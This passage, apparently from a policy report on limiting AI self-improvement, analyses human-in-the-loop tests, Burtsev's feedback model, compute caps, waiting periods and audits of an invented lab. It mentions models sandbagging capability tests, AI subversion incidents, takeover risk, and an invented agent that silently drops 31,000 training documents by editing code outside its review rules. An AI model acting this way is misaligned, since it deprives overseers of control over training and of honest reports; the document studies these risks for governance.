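This would help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4, because OpenAI's faster growth falls largely within the earlier comparison period. It also fits the view that factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. It can't address the redacted evidence that AI is sustaining the faster pace now. I find a mixture of the two most plausible, in which better training methods started the acceleration and AI labour is sustaining it, but the public data don't rule out nostalgebraist's version.

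### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind published a very different result in October. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. The two findings are easy to reconcile using Amdahl's law. If AI makes coding fifty times as fast but coding took only 20% of the cycle, the whole cycle becomes 1.24 times as fast.

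People remained involved in DeepMind's work, but that doesn't show how long the work waited for them, so it doesn't establish that they held DeepMind back. A shortage of chips could have had the same effect. A modest gain, such as 20% or 30%, might also be hard to detect because benchmark scores are noisy.

### Measuring the cost directly

Company-wide trends can't be used to separate the effect of human choice from that of everything else that changed in the same year. A laboratory could measure this effect much better by logging when each result was ready, when a person chose the next experiment, and when that job started and finished. The time between a result and the next choice is the human delay, and the rest of the time until the job finishes is mostly waiting for compute. If chips were busy with other useful work during the human delay, the laboratory should not count that delay as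 lost research time.

Logs would not show whether people or agents chose better experiments. To measure that, a laboratory could take 40 similar research problems, let people choose the experiments for a randomly selected 20 and let agents choose for the rest, with the same number of GPU-hours for each problem. After a month, reviewers would compare the results without knowing who had chosen the experiments. The agents' half of the trial would breach a strict experiment-choice test, so the law would need to let a regulator license it. The trial would be worth running before the limit took effect and again each year, because both the models' ability to choose good experiments and the supply of chips are changing quickly.

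## How fast AI could improve with humans in every cycle

A laboratory's models could improve dangerously fast even if people chose every experiment, selected every dataset and approved every new model. This is the most serious objection to both tests, because an inspector applying them would find nothing wrong at such a laboratory.

A generation here runs from the day the research agents start using one model to the day they start using its successor. Suppose human decisions add six days to each generation. This delay lengthens a generation by 10% if it would otherwise take two months, and by 43% if it would otherwise take two weeks. Human decisions therefore have little effect on speed unless generations are already short.

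Suppose each model is so much better at research that its successor takes half as long to build:

| Generation | Days without human decisions | Days with them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 66 | 10% |
| 2 | 30 | 36 | 20% |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | 40% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 80% |
| 5 | 3.75 | 9.75 | 160% |
| Total | 116 | 146 | 26% |

If the third model were the first dangerous one, it would arrive after 123 days instead of 105. The extra 18 days would be too short for a legislature to do much. The six days added to each generation also limit the laboratory to about 60 generations a year, which is still far too many to be reassuring.

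The assumption that each generation takes half as long as the one before is extreme, because pretraining a new base model takes weeks or months. Very short generations would probably come from further training an existing base model, which is also when hidden traits pass most easily from one model to the next.

The delay at least grows when it would be most useful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, argues that extra time is worth more late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are higher and the available AI systems can do more safety research. But a company under pressure could cut the six days to one by hiring more signers, and its old agents could keep working while the signers read.

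### When improvement sustains itself

Generations keep getting shorter only if better models speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Burtsev's September 2026 model turns this into a condition with four quantities:

- *Recursive gain*, a, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if the laboratory could use all of it.
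- *Operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training.
- *Frontier hardening*, σ, is how much the same improvement lowers later productivity by using up the easier ideas.
- *Delay*, τ, is the time before the improvement returns as better research agents.

The first three give a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

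R = χa ÷ σ

If R is above 1, a small improvement has larger effects with each cycle. If R is below 1, the effects fade.

For example, suppose an improvement would raise research productivity by 3% and 80% of that gain survives, leaving 2.4%. If the improvement also makes further progress 2% harder, R is 1.2 and research amplifies itself. If only half the gain survives, R is 0.75 and research doesn't amplify itself.

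The formula for R doesn't include the delay, so an approval that always comes eventually leaves R unchanged, however long it takes. It slows self-amplification but can't prevent it. When research is very fast, the effect of a small improvement grows by at most a factor of R<sup>1/τ</sup> a year, where τ is the delay in years. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, the effect grows by at most 44% a year (1.2²). Adding six days of approvals to the delay would lower that limit to 42%.

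People can lower R by rejecting AI's contributions, because that reduces closure. Closure can also fall if reviewers can't keep up. If they have time to assess only 30 of 200 proposed improvements, the laboratory loses the benefit of the other 170, though this is less than 85% of the gain if they start with the most promising ones. But reviewers who take part in every decision may still let 90% of the gain through, so their presence is no evidence that R is below 1.

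#### What the model derives and assumes

The threshold at R = 1 follows from applying standard stability theory for systems with delays to Burtsev's equation for the growth of capability. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a similar condition. The equation also implies that more staff or chips speed up growth without changing R, at least in the basic version of the model. It further implies that if a research approach has a fixed limit, progress near that limit becomes so hard that R falls below 1 again, so crossing the threshold doesn't mean growth will continue forever.

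The numbers in the scenarios are assumptions. Burtsev places today's AI at 0 and the limit of the current approach at 1, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad human-level competence, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The delay is half a year. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI improves. Without any feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date loosely based on expert surveys. The scenarios then differ only in recursive gain:

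| Recursive gain | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured recursive gain directly, so the table can't show which row is closest to reality. Genewein and colleagues likewise say it is unknown when frictions would start to slow automated AI research.

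The second row shows that R does not measure speed, since superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback even though R never reaches 1. Progress can also speed up for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI dates one such acceleration to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

Burtsev's formula for these scenarios also gives a rough idea of what a limit on closure could achieve. If x is the level of capability,

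R = aχ(1 − x) ÷ 2

With a recursive gain of 3, R peaks at about 1.06 as closure rises. If a law somehow held closure at 0.5, R would never exceed 0.75. With a gain of 6 and closure still held at 0.5, R would start at 1.5 and stay above 1 until AI was a third of the way to the limit. Making people discard half of AI's contribution would therefore prevent self-amplification at a gain of 3 but only shorten it at a gain of 6.

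Inspecting laboratories one at a time could also miss the problem, because they learn from each other. If each of three laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own work and gains 0.25 from each of the other two, the industry's R is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, although no laboratory reaches 1 by itself. Burtsev compared three ways of organising the industry, and the one with the most sharing had the shortest interval between AGI and superintelligence, 2.8 years, even though its laboratories put in the least effort.

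### What human involvement is for

One argument is that if speed is the danger, a ban shouldn't measure human involvement at all. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 newsletter essay, describes a brilliant researcher with many automated junior researchers to test her ideas. It cites Amodei's estimate that algorithmic improvements made by people let a laboratory get about four times as much from the same compute each year. With automated researchers, the multiple could rise to 4.8, 8 or even 40, although the essay describes 40 as unlikely.

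People could set the direction of research in all of these cases. If the researcher gave her agents specific hypotheses with budgets and end dates, an inspector would record the same human choices at 4.8 as at 40. The inspector would have to measure compute or the models' abilities to tell the two laboratories apart.

This argument is largely right about pace, though Amdahl's law implies that human choice could slow progress significantly where compute is plentiful. It is less convincing about misalignment, because a successor trained on data selected by a misaligned judge would still have the same faults, even if it arrived later.

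#### Understanding and the power to stop

Others value human involvement even when it does not slow progress. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group that was asked to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The group was part of an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Its members first had to ask whether a process counted as recursive self-improvement if people only supplied hardware or approved each step.

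Conitzer worries that under that arrangement, people will stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Judges who decide on bail already tend to defer to software that labels a defendant "high-risk". A person reviewing a superhuman AI's case for an even more capable successor would be in a much weaker position than those judges.

Even so, Conitzer considers being in the loop essential to good judgment. Leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and Conitzer isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. A laboratory can't write a filter for a failure nobody has thought of, so someone has to be close enough to the work to notice it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes a related recommendation that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of training and testing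 even as those processes become automated.

This supports the training-input test better than it supports a speed limit. A researcher who understands a dataset may spot a fault and keep it out of the successor, although she would probably miss a trait hidden in lists of numbers. The power to stop could slow progress far more than six days of delay, but only if somebody uses it, and executives who expect a rival to continue have a strong reason not to.

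People also need time to understand new research. If a two-week generation contained as much of it as a two-month generation used to, they would have less than a quarter of the time to understand it. Conitzer thinks a real takeoff might be too fast or too complicated for people to stay in the loop at all, so anyone who wants humans involved so that they understand the research has a reason to want a limit on pace too.

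#### Joint human and AI improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that AI research would be both safer and faster with humans involved. The two Meta researchers want companies to build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that replaces them. Foerster earlier helped create The AI Scientist, which does research without people.

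Weston and Foerster propose that people and AI jointly choose problems, create benchmarks, design and run experiments, and analyse errors. Developers would measure how well a model collaborates and train it to do better, as they already do for coding. Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI should find major new methods sooner together because their skills are complementary. People would also have a chance to steer at every step.

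The proposal fits the experiment-choice test well, and it could satisfy the training-input test if people also selected the data. But its goal is superintelligence. Weston and Foerster expect success to produce a system that can improve itself, and they present the speed of their route as an advantage. A laboratory that followed their plan would therefore defeat the purpose of a ban meant to slow AI down, even though it complied with the rule.

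The case for safety is stronger, since people who help design each experiment have more chances to notice a fault than an executive who reads a summary. However, their position paper includes no experiment comparing joint research with autonomous research, and it dates from a time when people still did most AI research. In Wen and colleagues' later experiment, agents did worse when people prescribed their workflow. If collaboration becomes slower than autonomy, companies will have a commercial reason to abandon it, and only a law would keep people involved.

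### Limits on pace

A law could supplement either test with a direct limit on speed. The main proposals would restrict how much compute goes into making AI more capable, which models may do AI research, or how capable a model may become before its safeguards improve.

#### Compute caps

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Since a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish the code and results of nearly everything in the 25%. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

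The share reserved for customers has a loophole. A company could sell computing power to a partner that used it to generate training data, then buy that data. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on what their customers do.

Dean and Larsen estimate that their 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable system. Most of the delay from a constant cap also comes while models are still relatively weak, when AI Futures Project considers time least valuable.

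Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether extra safety research has to come at the expense of capabilities research. In the paper's economic model, a company moves compute from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The result depends on how readily extra compute produces safety knowledge, which nobody knows. The model also doesn't account for a legislature's need for time.

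#### Waiting periods

A waiting period requires a laboratory's agents to keep using an older model for some time after a new one is ready. The laboratory can continue its research, but improvements take longer to feed back into it. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models at least nine months old to do AI research.

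In Burtsev's model, a waiting period lengthens the delay as approvals do, but by much more. The table shows the most a small improvement's effect could grow in a year if R were 1.2 and the whole wait were added to each cycle.

| Added delay | 60-day cycle | 14-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 times | 116 times |
| 6 days of approvals | 2.7 times | 28 times |
| 14-day wait | 2.5 times | 11 times |
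| 90-day wait | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 9-month wait | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

The value of R is invented, and these figures are upper limits on the growth of one improvement's effects, not forecasts of total progress. Still, a waiting period could be a good supplement to human approval, because a 90-day wait nearly eliminates the advantage of a two-week cycle but has much less effect on a laboratory whose cycles are already long. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly therefore have less reason to oppose the wait. Signers could do their six days of reading during the wait, so the two requirements together need not take longer than the wait alone.

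*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a more detailed forecasting model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

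The estimates for waiting periods assume the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it could miss a series of small updates. A rule based on the age of the weights would avoid this problem. An auditor would still have to decide what counts as AI research and would need the verified compute accounts that Lifland recommends.

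elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would have more effect later.

#### Capability checkpoints

Amodei also supports capability thresholds. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he describes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach a certain level of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. A company that reached a threshold would have to stop and show that it had met this condition before continuing.

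A checkpoint ties the length of a delay to the danger, so a company whose safeguards kept up might never have to stop, while one with a misaligned model might have to wait a year. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying current models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a similar rule. If automated research passed a risk threshold, the rule would give companies an incentive to move resources from the risky work into new applications or into making further automation safer.

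The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland expects constant disputes over such judgments and prefers compute caps for now. AI Futures Project's own version shows how hard it would be to set an acceptable level of risk. In its example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could then run a risk of roughly 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

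Companies might also train their models to score badly on the tests used to decide whether they have reached a checkpoint. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a copy of the model on research tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. This method requires access to the weights and a skilled team for every important model. An auditor checking a waiting period mainly needs to know when the company finished training each model and which models its research agents have been using.

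## Assessing one laboratory under each test

Every limit on automation or pace needs someone outside the laboratory to check that the laboratory complies. In December 2026, an outside assessor would get most of the necessary evidence only if the laboratory volunteered it.

### What an outside assessor can obtain

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far a company has automated its research and how well people oversee it. Five are especially useful for judging who makes the decisions.

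| Metric | What the company records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in each decision | Staff may understate it |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and which actions need human review | Staff may grant exceptions easily or approve without thinking |
| Distribution of compute | Shares for pretraining, experiments, internal agents, customers and so on | Companies may classify the same job differently |
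| Oversight retrospectives | How often AI-made work turns out to have defects, by the kind of review it had | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors or hide misbehavior | It omits attempts that nobody detects |

Permission lists are among the easiest to start with, since a company that uses agents has already decided what they may do. Retrospectives take the most work, but they could show whether human review achieves anything. Suppose defects turn up in 2% of the code changes that people reviewed and in 2% of those they didn't. Then either the reviewers catch very little or they get the riskiest changes, and an assessor could find out which by reading a sample of the changes.

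Other metrics are less informative about a particular project. For example, compute spending could rise as a share of all research spending because agents are replacing staff or because chips have become more expensive.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics record automation only after it has happened, which may leave little time to act on a worrying trend. A company that fears government intervention might also understate its automation. They suggest that outside organisations corroborate the figures or run the staff surveys themselves. The metrics are only a proposal, so companies can ignore both them and the suggested checks.

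#### Binding duties

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also give the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

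These reports would help only a little in applying either test, since a laboratory can assess its catastrophic risks without recording who chose each experiment. According to CalMatters, the law also exempts the reports from public records requests, so an assessor who doesn't work for the state would need the laboratory's permission to read them.

California's November recommendations would go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they call for mandatory independent oversight, wider incident reporting and transparency into automated AI research. They would require companies to undergo independent testing, but they are not yet law. Newsom had recently signed two related laws, one creating a framework for organisations that verify AI safety and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Newsroom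 America reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

Becker's bill would provide the most regular evidence if it passed. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would require independently verified monthly safety reports. It would also limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories could spend on recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, so it would need fairly detailed compute records.

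#### Voluntary access

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they also promised to form internal safety teams by then and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are voluntary, and because the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, a company could meet the hiring pledge just by signing a contract by the end of 2026.

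An evaluator placed inside a laboratory can learn more than one who receives a report, because she can ask for a particular log and question the person named in it. Pistillo and colleagues say companies and governments have recently shown interest in such arrangements. But these arrangements are also voluntary, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary access will be enough in the long run, and they propose a federal reporting standard under which companies could report confidentially to the government and independent assessors would check the reports.

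### An invented laboratory

Ashmere is an invented laboratory, and all the figures for it are invented too. It gives an assessor full access to five projects for a quarter of 13 weeks, which is more generous than any real laboratory has been. She applies three rules:

- **Experiment-choice test:** In each project, named people must choose the experiments that use at least half of the experimental compute. Approving a batch doesn't count as choosing, and repairs don't count as experiments.
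- **Training-input test:** A named person must admit each AI-made change to the training recipe or data selection, and each batch of AI-written practice tasks after reading a sample. A person must also approve any AI grader and regularly check its work.
- **Approval rule:** Two named people must sign before any run above 10,000 GPU-hours, counting all compute since the last signed checkpoint. They must sign again if the code or data changes, and before research agents start using new weights.

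#### Autocompletion in training code

Ashmere's engineers use autocompletion when they write the code that will train the next model. The assessor asks for the tool's usage log, the code's version history and the review records. Autocompletion supplied 58% of the characters in the new code, but she finds that the engineers designed all 50 of the changes she sampled and that a colleague reviewed each one before it was merged.

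The most likely mistake is failing the project because of the 58%. If she ranked the five projects by their share of AI-written code, this one could easily look more automated than the weekly list of experiments, which involves very little code.

#### Repairing failed runs

When a training job crashes, a coding agent finds the cause, fixes it and restarts the job. It made 1,640 repairs in the quarter. The assessor asks for the agent's permission list, the code before and after 60 randomly chosen repairs, and every repair to the next model's training run.

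Of the 60 repairs, 57 fixed ordinary faults such as a full disk. In the other three, the agent ran experiments that no person chose, trying several training settings and keeping the one that gave the best score. If the sample is representative, there were about 80 such cases in the quarter, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17 to 230.

A more serious case occurred during repairs to the next model's training run. The software that loads training documents kept crashing on some long tables, so the agent set it to skip 31,000 documents. The permission list required human review for changes to training data, but the agent had edited the loading software, which the list classed as code. Two executives approved the restart without knowing about the missing documents.

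An assessor could easily miss this by accepting Ashmere's description of the work as repairs and checking only whether the jobs ran again.

#### Searching for a recipe overnight

Each weekday evening, a researcher tells a group of agents to improve the model's score on long documents. By morning, the agents have run 60 experiments of about 40 GPU-hours each. Over 65 nights, that comes to 3,900 experiments and about 156,000 GPU-hours. The researcher studies the best recipe change from each night and adopts nine of the 65.

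The assessor asks for the researcher's instructions, a sample of the agents' transcripts, and the scheduler's log showing which result led to each new job. She also wants the code for the nine adopted changes and the reasons for rejecting the other 56. When she asks the researcher to name an experiment on the model's training that the goal would have ruled out, he can't think of one.

He chose only the goal. The log lists him as the owner of every job, so the most likely mistake is to conclude that he also chose the experiments.

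#### Writing and grading practice tasks

Agents write coding tasks for the next model's reinforcement learning, and an AI judge grades that model's attempts. In the first week, a researcher read 500 tasks and approved a filter, which then admitted 120,000 tasks over the quarter. In week 6, Ashmere switched to a newer model to write the tasks. Nobody has read any tasks or checked any grades since the first week.

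People chose the six experiments that tested whether the tasks helped, and these experiments used 90,000 GPU-hours. Two executives approved the large training run and, later, the use of the new weights.

The assessor asks for the provenance records, the accepted and rejected tasks, the versions of the writer, filter and judge, and a sample of graded attempts. She reads 200 accepted tasks and finds no flaws, but up to about 1.5% of the tasks, or 1,800, could still be flawed without that result being surprising. She is more likely to make the mistake of passing the project because the tasks look good, which is no evidence that a person selected them.

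#### Approving a weekly list

Every Monday, a manager and three senior researchers discuss 40 experiments that agents have proposed. Over 13 meetings they approved 511 of 520, rejecting nine that duplicated earlier work. The meetings averaged 25 minutes, or less than 40 seconds per proposal. The approved experiments used 77,000 GPU-hours.

The assessor asks for the lists, the minutes, the times when people opened the attachments, and the ideas the agents left out. The most likely error is to treat the nine rejections as evidence that people were choosing experiments. In those rejections, people removed duplicates but never decided that one experiment was a better use of compute than another.

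According to the scheduler's log, an experiment in week 7 used 7,000 GPU-hours, and a second in week 9 continued from the first one's last checkpoint and used 6,000 more. Together they exceeded the 10,000-hour limit, but only the manager had signed.

### The verdicts

| Project | Experiment-choice test | Training-input test | Approval rule | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion | Pass | Pass | Pass | Failing it for its share of AI-written code |
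| Repairs | Unclear | Fail | Pass | Accepting that every repair is only a repair |
| Overnight recipe search | Fail | Pass | Pass | Counting a goal as a choice of experiments |
| Practice tasks | Pass | Fail | Pass | Passing it because the tasks look good |
| Weekly list | Fail | Pass | Fail, for one run | Counting approval as choice |

The repair project's first verdict is unclear because the rule exempts repairs but doesn't cover a repair that turns into an experiment. If the estimated 80 cases count as experiments, the project fails because people chose none of them. That would be harsh for a few hours of computing, so a drafter might exempt projects whose agents use very little experimental compute.

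The other two verdicts on repairs differ because the executives approved a run as a whole. They could have refused the restart, but they could not have chosen to keep the 31,000 documents in, because nobody told them about the change. No person decided to remove the documents, and the successor may now be worse at reading long tables as a result.

The overnight search fails the autonomy test because agents chose thousands of experiments, but it passes the loop-closure test because only nine of their ideas reached the next model, each after a person had studied it. The failure matters to anyone worried about pace. If the law also capped discretionary compute at 50,000 GPU-hours a quarter, this project alone would use three times the allowance. The pass is somewhat reassuring about misalignment, although the researcher saw only the 65 ideas that the agents ranked highest. The approval rule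 didn't affect the search because a full night used only 2,400 GPU-hours.

The practice tasks get the opposite verdicts. People chose every experiment in the project, but the successor trained on tasks that nobody had read and grades that nobody had checked. The executives signed off only on the run and the finished model. Excluding repairs, people chose 28% of Ashmere's experiments, measured by compute, and all of those were in this project. It therefore has the best record on human choice of experiments but one of the worst on training inputs.

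The weekly list fails the experiment-choice test because the agents decided which experiments were worth running. It passes the training-input test because it led to only two recipe changes, and a researcher reviewed each before it went into the next model. It also fails the approval rule, but Ashmere would have broken that rule even if a person had designed both halves of the 13,000-hour run.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as happening without human involvement. None of the five projects would have met that definition or California's similar one.

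### Passing without reducing the risk

Ashmere could improve its verdicts in the next quarter without doing anything about the dangers behind them.

To pass the experiment-choice test, the agents could propose 50 experiments a week instead of 40, adding ten that are sensible but less promising. The minutes would show people at the Monday meeting choosing among real alternatives and cutting ten, but the same 40 would probably run. The assessor could check whether people nearly always cut the ideas that the agents described least enthusiastically. A few weeks of lists wouldn't prove much, however, since good researchers would cut weak ideas too.

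To pass the training-input test, a researcher could read 50 practice tasks from each weekly batch, admit the batch and look at a few of the judge's grades. This would take a few hours a week. Over the quarter she would read 650 of the 120,000 tasks. If 20 of them taught the model to react to a rare phrase, she would have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one, and she might well not recognise it. The next model would almost certainly train on the same tasks as it would have without her review.

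The approval rule is the easiest to satisfy. For any experiment that continues an earlier run past 10,000 GPU-hours, the agents could attach the recipe, data manifest and planned tests, and a second executive could sign after the meeting. Ashmere would then have a complete record, even though nobody had examined the run any more closely. The assessor would need a comprehension audit or a seeded test to discover this.
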